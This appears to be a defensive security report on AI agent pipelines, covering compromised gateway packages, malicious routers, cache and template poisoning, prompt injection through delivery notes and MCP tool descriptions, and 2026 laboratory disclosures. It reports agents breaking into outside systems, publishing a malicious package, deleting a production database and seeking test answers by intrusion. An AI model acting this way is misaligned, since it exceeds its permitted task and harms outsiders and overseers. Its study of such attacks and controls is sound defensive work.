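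PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions and 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the other numbers better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute. PyPI also received its first user report only after 79 minutes.

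PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took the newest version available. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package an application uses, would have prevented that. So would a "cooldown", which means waiting a few days before installing a new release, although this also delays urgent security fixes. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions. Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers never changed it.

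Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI reports that the malware changed any model's answers. But some of it was in the gateway's main server file, which handles requests and answers, and code there could have changed them.

A shop can also rent its gateway from a third party, usually called a router. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate encrypted connection to the model provider. By design, the router's operator therefore has access to everything in plain text. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the agent cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

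Some router operators abuse their position. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers bought from online marketplaces and shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 injected malicious code into responses. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned. An injection rate of about 2% is high for services with access to every password an agent handles, but these were mostly free services of unknown origin, so the rate is weak evidence about routers from established companies.

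The finding also shows how an incident record can mislead. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) describes real cryptocurrency theft. A coin was taken, but from a wallet that was part of an experiment, so a reader counting victims from the summary would count one too many.

Testing a router with sample requests gives limited assurance. If it alters one response in 1,000 at random, the chance that n test requests all come back clean is

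(1 − 0.001)^n

which is still about 61% after 500 tests. Two of the routers that Liu and colleagues examined were more selective and misbehaved only under certain conditions. If no test request meets the condition, no number of tests will find the problem.

### Caches shared between users

A cache stores results for reuse. A gateway may cache whole answers and return one when a similar question comes in. An engine may cache the intermediate results of processing the start of a prompt, so it doesn't have to reprocess the shop's standing instructions for every customer.

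An adversary who can write to a store of answers can plant a false one, which every customer with a matching question will get without the model running. A false refund policy would be easy to plant this way, but a false answer about a particular refund would be harder because each order has its own number. Altering an engine's intermediate results could change what the model treats as its instructions while the logged prompt still looked right.

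The shop could have a sample of requests bypass the cache and compare the new answers with the cached ones. At most temperatures the wording will vary even without tampering, so the comparison has to focus on facts and tool calls. A separate cache for each customer would confine a planted answer to one person but lose much of the saving from caching.

There is less evidence for cache tampering than for the other kinds. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, mentions prompt caching only as one place from which private data enters a model. Caches play no part in the published accounts of the LiteLLM and ShadowMQ cases. If a catalogue included cache tampering today, its evidence field would have to read "none cited", at least for deliberate attacks.

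### The returned stream and its tool calls

An agent's answer can include an explanation for people to read and a tool call for software to carry out. An adversary on the return path can change the tool call and leave the explanation as it was. For example, a customer could read that a shop is refunding €40 for a kettle while the payment service receives a request for €400.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on four widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Without extra safeguards, the agents stopped none of them. A list of permitted actions and a language model that reviewed each response both helped in some settings, but neither stopped all the changes. Both safeguards check only the response that arrived and have no copy of the one the provider sent.

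The shop's tool executor could check the refund against the price of the item. Checking only the agent's €500 ceiling or the order's €440 total would not be enough, because a €400 refund is below both. A command telling a coding agent to install a package is harder to check, because there is often no record of which package was right.

The shop can compare logged arguments from both ends only if it runs the engine itself. If it buys answers from a provider, it needs something from the provider to compare with, such as a signature on each response that the agent can verify. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that no provider enforced this kind of integrity between the model and the client.

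### What a signature proves

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature over a list of all the files in a model. For files f_1 to f_n, the developer computes a hash H of each and signs the list with the key k:

M = (H(f_1), …, H(f_n)), s = Sign(k, M)

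The shop checks the signature s with the developer's public key, then recomputes the hash of each file on its own disk. If any hash doesn't match, the whole model fails the check. The signed list has to cover every file in the model, because signing only the weights would leave a separately stored template unprotected.

CoSAI advises developers to sign models as early as possible, because an insider could change a model after training but before publication, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered version. Users should verify the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

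A valid signature proves only that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them. Signed files can also come with claims, such as the model's score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it since, but the score could still be wrong.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model holds for distributors who only pass the files on, but not for those who convert them. Developers usually release large, full-precision files, and volunteers convert them into the smaller ones that many people run. Conversion changes the hashes, so the developer's signature no longer applies. A volunteer can sign a converted file that contains a poisoned template, and the signature check will succeed.

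CoSAI's more advanced signing levels deal with part of this by linking each converted model to its original in a chain of signatures. The shop would then know who converted the model, but it would still have to trust that person or repeat the conversion itself.

### What attestation proves

Even if the file on disk is correct, the server may be using a different one. Attestation lets a client check a running system from outside. Special hardware sets aside an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the software loaded there, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The client compares the measurement with the expected value before sending any data. Confidential inference means running a model inside such an enclave to hide the user's data, the model's weights or both from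 whoever operates the servers.

A measurement identifies a compiled program, but auditors normally read source code, so they could miss malicious code added by a compromised build computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend, among other methods, reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source and check that they get the same program.

They also list remaining risks. Third-party packages in the enclave can have flaws. An attacker can bring back an old enclave with a known flaw if nobody has revoked its access to the decryption keys. Data will also be exposed on its way to the separate chips that do most of a model's calculations unless the protection extends to those chips.

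In the proposed design, the enclave program is a general loader that can run many different models. Its measurement would confirm that the right loader is running, but the shop would need further evidence to know which weights, template and temperature the program had loaded.

The same technique can protect a rented router. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router that keeps the code for carrying requests and responses inside an enclave and leaves tasks such as billing outside. AEGIS stopped four kinds of attack that worked against an ordinary router, and it added about six milliseconds to each request. The operator can still make requests fail, and the protection depends on honest providers and sound hardware.

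Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so somebody still has to read the code and decide whether it is safe. AEGIS makes this easier by keeping the trusted part to 851 lines. In a small trial, they planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to audit it. One found all ten and the other found eight.

None of this shows that the approved model behaves well. A developer might unknowingly train a model on poisoned data, sign it properly and run it in an attested enclave. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, accept that integrity checks cannot rule out the hidden behaviour this can cause. They propose a gate that admits, quarantines or blocks each model based on the evidence supplied with it. A model with too little evidence waits for a person to review it. The idea is sensible, but the paper has only a plan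 for testing the gate, with no results.

### How finely should a catalogue divide these threats?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) groups model files, software packages, prompt templates and training data under one supply-chain heading, with a single description of the attacker's position and goal. Such a broad entry is easy to find and goes out of date slowly, but a company can sign its models, mark "supply chain" as done and remain exposed to most of the threats the heading covers. The table below applies several checks to three of the cases.

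| Check | Poisoned template | LiteLLM packages | Malicious router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the model files | Notices, if the shop insists on the original developer's signature | No help | No help |
| Lock file for software packages | No help | Keeps the malicious versions out | No help |
| Comparison with the published original | Notices, but also flags legitimate edits | Notices, because the public source was clean | No help, because the client cannot see what code the router runs |
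| Attested gateway | No help | Notices, if the client expects the measurement of a clean version | Prevents changes, if the attested code is sound |
| Refund amount compared with the item's price | Stops the wrong refund | No help against stolen passwords | Stops the wrong refund |
| Who can deal with the cause | Whoever published the file, or the site that hosts it | LiteLLM and PyPI | The customer, by changing to another router |

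No check works in all three cases, and different people have to act in each. A single entry with one list of mitigations would hide these differences.

An entry for every component has the opposite fault. ShadowMQ would need six entries for one mistake, and the vLLM entry would describe an engine that is no longer vLLM's default. The split between CWE and CVE works better, because CWE has one lasting entry for unpacking untrusted data and CVE can add or update a record for each affected product.

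Broader groups of components stay usable for longer. Smith and Ingram use five: models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. But a chat template arrives with the model and runs in the engine, so two analysts could easily put the same attack in different groups.

Xie and colleagues suggest a different principle. They argue that their four kinds of router attack all depend on access to plain text, so removing that access would stop all four. This is a good reason to keep them in one entry for prevention. A single entry works less well for detection, because a router that only copies passwords leaves every answer unchanged, and a check on refund amounts would not detect it.

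A workable rule is to create a separate entry when a problem needs a different check to detect it or a different party to fix it. Product names and versions can go in the examples, which are easier to update. For the serving pipeline, this rule would give separate entries for altered model packages, malicious releases of serving software, and intermediaries that read or change traffic. An entry for cache tampering could wait for better evidence. Entries divided this way would still need updating, but less often. For example, if providers start signing their responses, the advice on detecting a malicious router will need rewriting, but the entry's name and scope can stay.

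A catalogue's format limits how closely its entries can follow such a rule. ATLAS can divide a broad technique into sub-techniques. An OWASP Top 10 has only ten entries, so its Supply Chain entry has to stay broad, and the text under the heading has to cover the differences in detection and responsibility.

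## When is an agent's use of a tool unauthorised?

The shop's agent can make a refund it should not have made even if nobody tampers with the serving pipeline and every tool call arrives exactly as the model wrote it. The shop gave the agent a credential, which is the key or token it presents to other systems, and with it a general right to make refunds. The agent can therefore make a refund that is within that right but has nothing to do with the customer's request.

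### Four bad calls and one access check

Suppose again that the customer wants €40 back for the cracked kettle and is happy with the €400 coffee machine. The agent could make any of these calls:

1. A forbidden call. The agent tries to cancel another customer's order. Its credential covers only lookups and refunds of up to €500, so the order system refuses.
2. A mistaken call. The model mixes up the two items and refunds the coffee machine, which the customer never asked for.
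3. An injected call. A prompt injection in the delivery note makes the agent refund the coffee machine.
4. A self-chosen call. The payment service keeps rejecting the kettle refund because of a fault in that item's record. The agent refunds the coffee machine instead, so that the customer gets some money and it can close the case.

The order system stops the forbidden call with an access check, which looks up whether a given credential may perform a given action on a given object:

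allowed = check(credential, action, object)

The mistaken, injected and self-chosen calls all produce the same request, a €400 refund for the coffee machine under the agent's credential. The check gives the same result for identical requests, so it allows all three. It would also allow the refund for a customer whose coffee machine really had broken. Lowering the limit to €100 would block the bad refunds, but it would block that legitimate one too. Comparing the amount with the item's price helps against tampering but not here, because the coffee machine cost €400.

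Access checks suit ordinary software better than agents. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's request for information, explains that traditional software executes predefined instructions, whereas agents interpret what they read and choose their own actions. An organisation therefore has to trust an agent's judgement as well as its execution.

An agent may also be checked only once. Kovalsky, who works for a security vendor, describes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* how an agent authenticates at the start of a session and then acts with credentials that stay valid throughout. Systems that re-check users during a session mostly look for human signals, such as a change of location. Kovalsky adds that an agent's permissions tend to grow, because it inherits access from the systems it connects to and because broad access is quicker to set up. After a few months, the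 agent may be able to make tool calls that the organisation meant to forbid.

IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and chose on its own to delete a production database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm them.

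Requiring confirmation is a good remedy for large refunds, but it is much harder to apply to everything an agent does. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports figures from BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. Over four weeks, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests from people. That is nearly ten commands per request, and a person who had to approve each one would probably stop reading them.

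### The confused deputy

The injected refund is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to do something that the program is authorised to do but they are not. The name comes from a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing data.

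The access check in Hardy's story worked correctly. The failure occurred because the compiler used its own authority to carry out a user's request. The usual remedy is to make the program use the requester's authority when it acts for the requester.

The shop could do this by taking away the agent's general right to make refunds. When the customer selects the kettle on a returns form, the website would issue a one-time permission for a refund of up to €40 on that item, and the agent would pass that permission to the payment service. The injected, mistaken and self-chosen refunds would then all fail.

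This works because the shop sets the permission before the model reads any outside text. If the model wrote the permission itself after reading the order record, the delivery note could influence the permission too. Hardy's compiler at least received the file name in a separate field, while a model receives everything as one long text. The drawback is that customers would have to fill in a form, and the shop presumably bought an agent so that customers could explain the problem in their own words.

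### When one agent asks another

Suppose the shop splits the work between a support agent, which talks to customers but cannot make payments, and a refund agent, which makes payments at the support agent's request. The injected note now reaches only the support agent, which asks for a €400 refund. The refund agent receives a well-formed request from another of the shop's agents. The payment service checks the refund agent's credential and records only that agent in its log.

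Let A_customer, A_support and A_refund be the sets of actions that each party may request or carry out. In effect, the payment service applies A_refund alone. A stricter rule would allow only the actions found in all three sets:

A_customer ∩ A_support ∩ A_refund

To apply that rule, the payment service needs information about who else was involved. A delegation token can carry this information by recording whom an agent is acting for and what it may do. Each agent that passes the token on can narrow the permission but not widen it. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, lists delegation tokens and the chains of trust between services among the things a company should catalogue before an incident.

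Even a complete chain doesn't prove that the customer wanted the refund. If the customer's permission covers the whole order, the misled support agent can pass on a valid request to refund the coffee machine.

Delegation also makes an agent harder to stop. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed the need to trace actions across several agents. They also warned that isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent can keep acting through other connected services. Somebody also has to revoke its credentials.

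An account holder may not know there is a problem. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside model providers had leaked. Some users saw unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder could cancel a leaked key, through the provider that issued it.

### Poisoned descriptions and signed manifests

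Some of the text that guides an agent's tool calls comes from third parties. When a tool connects through MCP, the protocol for outside tools, the operator of the tool's server supplies the description that the model reads, and a hostile operator can put an instruction in it. For example, the shop might add a parcel-tracking tool whose description tells agents to refund the whole order whenever a parcel is late. The model would read that instruction in every conversation, even if it never called the tracker. The harmful call would go to the genuine refund tool, so inspecting that tool would reveal nothing wrong.

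A signed manifest helps with part of this problem. It lists a tool's name, description and arguments, and the publisher signs it so that the shop can detect alterations by anyone else, as with model files. If the shop also keeps a copy of the version it approved, it will notice when the publisher changes the description later. The signature doesn't help if the publisher wrote the poisoned sentence in the first place, or if a tool with an accurate description returns poisoned results.

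Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution*, extend the idea from the tool to each individual request. In their design for MCP, every tool call gets its own manifest

M = (M_u, M_m, τ)

where M_u holds the fields a user can see, M_m the inputs for the model, and τ a timestamp that makes old requests expire. The system first tests the manifest against a list of policy rules, and a single failure blocks the call. If the manifest passes, a hardware module that guards the secret key signs its hash. The system verifies the signature before the tool runs and adds the manifest to a log built so that any later edit is detectable.

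Jamshidi and colleagues tested the design on batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic requests with three language models. The security steps added less than 5% to the running time. Verification succeeded in only about 80% of cases at every batch size, although the abstract describes the acceptance of valid requests as near-perfect. The largest source of errors was a revoked key, with more than 7,400 failures in the batch of 50,000. A second key handled more than 80% of the requests in that batch. The system may have correctly refused requests under the revoked key, but the paper doesn't separate correct refusals from failures of valid requests.

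The paper's security argument puts a limit on the chance of a successful attack:

P_attack ≤ P_forge + P_replay + P_tamper

The terms stand for forging a signature, reusing an old request and altering the log, and good cryptography makes all of them tiny. But the sum has no term for a request that the agent should never have made and that the system signs correctly. Jamshidi and colleagues expect the policy rules to stop prompt-based attacks, which works only if the rules cover the harmful request. A €500 limit on refunds would allow the €400 refund, while a rule against refunding items the customer didn't select would block it, even without a signature.

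The log is the more useful part for the shop because it would preserve reliable evidence of what the agent requested, even if one of its staff later wanted to change that evidence. However, Jamshidi and colleagues did not test insider or supply-chain attacks, so this benefit is inferred from the design rather than shown by experiment.

### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

In the second half of 2026, several AI laboratories reported that their own agents had acted on other people's systems without permission during tests. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 such accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. Its own tally, which also draws on other documented cases, is over 80.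 These totals depend heavily on what counts as one case. For example, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which could be counted as one case or as 20.

The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

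In one of these exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 targeted a real business that had the same name as a fictional company in the test, and reached the business's production database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes an exercise in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its practice target out of reach. The model tried eight times to give up. When it could not exit, it broke into a stranger's machine and viewed one person's personal information. It had permission to attack the targets in the exercise, so the limit it exceeded was the boundary of the task. It is less clear whether the model knew it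 had left the exercise. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of the blocks of reasoning it wrote, and when Anthropic questioned it later, it always described the machine as part of the exercise.

The incident therefore looks partly like a mistaken call and partly like a self-chosen one. TechRadar says that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The same page mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions online. Better isolation could have prevented the four incidents in the misconfigured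 exercises, but it would not suit a test that needs the internet.

Anthropic reported milder cases in October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes Claude models that submitted real government forms, accessed public data available only for a fee, and used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. In one test, the instructions told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it mistakenly expected another confirmation page.

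While on a page about an unsolved murder, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so it broke only an unwritten limit. The police department flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world effects.

The other laboratories' cases are harder to describe, because fewer details are public:

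- OpenAI: In July, agents built on its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation that should have kept them offline, as Lebanon24 reports. They were looking for answers to problems they could not solve. OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.
- Google: TechRadar reports that Gemini breached three companies in May, and that Google took about four months to confirm it.
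- Meta: Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* includes Meta among three laboratories that disclosed breaches of real organisations by prototype agents.

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent research organisation, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts and found the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened seven months earlier. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and, Anthropic says, no others of similar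 severity.

The false tip to the police went unnoticed for 72 days. Reuters made one of OpenAI's incidents public when it reported that the company's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access during a test and can block it. Until laboratories have used such monitoring for some time, the number of disclosed cases will partly reflect how hard each laboratory searched.

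### What "uninstructed" means in the US guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary key practices for such events. CISA and the NSA had already published guidance on adopting agents in May, as Kovalsky points out, although the National Law Review calls the October document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. The October document is narrower than the May guidance and is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy them.

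The agencies, which call AI "super intelligence" (SI), define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, as long as they define the scope of the task or protect human oversight, so the definition covers the unwritten limit in the police case. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

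An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if the agent was following a prompt injection or a hidden instruction trained into the model. The table applies this definition to the shop.

| Call | Access check | Evidence of the cause | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Refuses it | The log of refused calls | No, but perhaps a near-miss if nobody had directed the agent to try it |
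| Mistaken | Allows it | The customer's message, compared with the call | Possibly, if the loss is significant |
| Injected | Allows it | The text of the delivery note | No, because an adversary directed it |
| Self-chosen | Allows it | The agent's reasoning and earlier calls | Yes, if the loss is significant |

The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents, but one wrong refund of €400 may be too small to count as significant.

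The differences in the evidence column are a good reason for a catalogue to list these calls separately. OWASP's agentic list comes fairly close to doing this, with Agent Goal Hijack for injected calls, Tool Misuse and Exploitation for harmful use within the agent's permissions, and Rogue Agents for some calls the agent chose itself. Of the three bad refunds, ATLAS covers only the injected one because it is limited to attacks.

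#### The practices themselves

The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting. As the National Law Review summarises them, the agencies advise operators to:

- Prepare (practices 1 and 2): give agents as little access as possible, expect them to find and exploit misconfigurations, build ways to stop them quickly, and assess the risks before each run starts.
- Detect (3 and 4): define what each agent may do, monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs. Operators should also place "canaries", which are traps that reveal when an agent has left its intended area.
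- Respond (5 and 6): preserve evidence, including refused tool calls and the agent's reasoning, shut down the agent, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials it used.
- Recover (7): rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- Report (8 to 10): notify affected parties, including outsiders, meet legal reporting duties, share details with the government voluntarily and publish what they can.

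The advice on evidence may conflict with privacy law, because an agent's reasoning and tool calls can contain customers' personal data. The National Law Review recommends that companies reconcile the two before an incident.

#### Why injected actions are left out

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. NIST's existing incident guidance covers cybersecurity incidents, and Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists an AI system that is a victim or target as the role that fits NIST's working definition. Prompt injection involves an attacker, so security teams already have procedures for much of the response.

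The two causes also need different repairs. After an injection, the shop should find the hostile text and limit who can write to that field. If the agent chose to issue the refund itself, there is no hostile text, and the developer may have to change how it trains the model. The agencies warn against recovery methods that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

NIST may also divide its general guidance this way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The refund caused by injection would fall under the first part and the mistaken refund under the second.

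The boundary is reasonable for deciding what to repair, but it is hard to apply during an incident. BeyondTrust's expert, whose article Lebanon24 summarises, objects that investigators often don't know at first why an agent acted. They have only an identity, a set of permissions and a list of actions. The shop would know that its agent had refunded €400 long before it knew whether the delivery note was the cause.

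#### Outsiders and identity logs

The TechRadar piece objects more broadly that the document is not written for the organisations the agents harmed, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. The practices do tell laboratories to notify affected outsiders, but the document gives a hospital or shop that finds a stranger's agent in its systems very little advice on what to do before the notification arrives.

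The TechRadar article also notes that the agencies' list of layers to monitor omits identity. An identity log records which credential someone used, when and on what. It may be the only evidence available to an outsider, since the agent's reasoning is on the laboratory's servers, and it has the advantage that the agent doesn't write it. Mitiga sells security services and may benefit if companies pay more attention to such logs, but the point is sound. The agencies do ask laboratories to revoke credentials after an incident, but only those the laboratory controls, so a token issued by the outsider remains valid until the outsider cancels it.

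Identity logs cannot replace records of what the agent read and wrote. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that identity monitoring can miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents. The refund made by mistake, the one caused by an injection and the one the agent chose itself would all produce the same line in the payment service's log, with the agent's own valid credential. The shop can use that log to see that a refund was made, but it needs the agent's transcript to find out why.

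It also needs to keep both for long enough. Companies typically delete such logs after 90 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government health portal, which would have left the Australians six days to save the earliest records. Google's notice, after four months, would have come too late to save them.

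## How does a configuration change without anyone noticing?

The shop's agent can start making wrong refunds without any attack, bug or forbidden tool call if somebody has changed a setting since the shop tested it. This mismatch between the settings in use and the ones the shop approved is called configuration drift. Any resulting failure is usually silent, because a model with the wrong settings still answers every request.

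### Seven settings and who can change them

The table lists the settings that most affect how the shop's agent behaves. Nobody at the shop controls all of them, and outsiders can change several.

| Setting | What it determines | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model answers | The shop, or the provider if the shop uses an alias |
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions | The shop's staff; a gateway or provider may add text of its own |
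| Sampling settings | How the engine picks each token, including the temperature | The shop; the provider for any value the shop leaves blank |
| Tool schemas | The tool names, descriptions and arguments that the model sees | The shop's developers; for an outside tool, whoever runs its server |
| Permissions | What the agent's credential allows | Administrators at the shop and at the systems it connects to |
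| Filters | Which inputs and outputs the pipeline blocks or edits | The shop, the gateway's operator and the provider |
| Retrieval index | Which documents, such as the returns policy, the software can look up and copy into the prompt | Anyone who can edit a source document or rebuild the index |

An alias is a model name, such as "latest", that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. A team that uses one gets improvements without any work, but its old test results may come from a model it no longer uses. Naming a fixed version avoids this problem, although the provider can still update the engine that runs the model.

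Drift caused by the operator, in this case the shop, mostly consists of small, sensible changes. A support manager adds a line to the system prompt about being generous when parcels are late. A developer shortens the refund tool's description to save tokens, and a colleague rebuilds the index with a new returns policy. Each may test their own change, but nobody tests all three together. After a year of such changes, the agent may have little in common with the one the shop approved.

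An intruder can use the same settings to make a lasting change. Raising the refund limit once takes less work than planting a new delivery note for every order, and it looks like ordinary administration. ATLAS lists such changes as an attack technique.

A dishonest or careless insider is harder to classify. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new text was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that somebody bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident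 in February.

Grok's replies on X are public, so anybody could see that something was wrong. The shop's agent talks to one customer at a time, and a customer who receives €400 for a kettle may not report it. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, so people can read a change instead of inferring it from the replies. They can also examine changes that the company approved. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 users objected to a new instruction that told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased.

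### Loud and silent failures

Pandey and Singh built *FailureAtlas* around the difference between loud and silent failures. A loud failure produces an error code, a crash or some other signal that standard monitoring detects. A silent failure returns a success code with the wrong content. Pandey and Singh also sort failures by the layer in which they start, and the resulting grid has ten cells for five entries.

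| Layer | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Network and transport | One slow call blocks the whole gateway | None |
| Streaming and protocol | None | Tool-call index collision |
| State and session | None | Race condition in conversation histories |
| Model behaviour | None | None |
| Governance and cost | Request counter that never goes down; retry storm | None |

The two governance failures drew attention quickly because their effects were obvious. A gateway may count the requests in progress and refuse new ones above a limit. In LiteLLM, an error at the provider could cause the gateway to skip the step that lowered the count, so the count rose until the gateway refused every request even though none was running. In the retry storm, 100 agents received an error at the same moment, waited the same fixed time and retried together, which overloaded the provider each time. A quarter of the requests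 failed permanently. Adding a random delay to each retry solves this.

The silent failures took longer to understand. In the index collision, a LiteLLM bug joined the arguments of separate tool calls. The client saved the damaged string in its history and reported an error only on the next turn, so the developer first looked for a network fault. The race condition occurred because requests read a shared store of histories, waited for the model and then wrote the histories back, so the slower request overwrote what the faster one had added. This rarely happened with 5 concurrent sessions, but with 100, continuity fell to about 28%. Giving each conversation its own copy of the history fixed the problem.

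Pandey and Singh accepted a case only if it described a specific failure under identifiable conditions, had a lasting public link to a primary source, and had a cause they could fully explain. They searched the public bug reports of three gateways, LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter, and found dozens of candidates. Three met the criteria, all from LiteLLM. The other two entries, the race condition and the retry storm, come from stress tests that Pandey and Singh ran against a simulated provider. They acknowledge that this biases the catalogue towards the faults their tests were built to provoke.

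Despite strict rules, the evidence is not entirely consistent. The main text attributes the blocked gateway to a slow database query during a health check, while the appendix attributes it to an image download and cites a different bug report. These may be two separate bugs, and a reader checking the entry has to choose between them.

Five cases are also too few to support the claim that the most severe failures are silent. Three of the five were loud and two were silent, and the race condition happened in a test, where it harmed no customers. The evidence much more strongly supports the narrower claim that silent failures are hard to find. Pandey and Singh noticed the race condition only because they were already measuring whether conversations stayed coherent.

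They found nothing for the model-behaviour row, which would include unannounced switches to a smaller or compressed model, and they call the empty row a finding. They are partly right, since reports that "the model got worse" rarely include a mechanism. But they searched the bug trackers of gateways, where few people would report a fault inside a model provider. Their rules also allow postmortems, which companies publish after a failure, and some of those explain such faults in detail.

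### What providers found when they investigated

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Anyone who landed on a wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation.
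- **Stray characters.** A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an answer in English could contain a Thai greeting.
- **Missing tokens.** New sampling code exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chips. The engine sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic removed it in the belief that it had fixed the cause.

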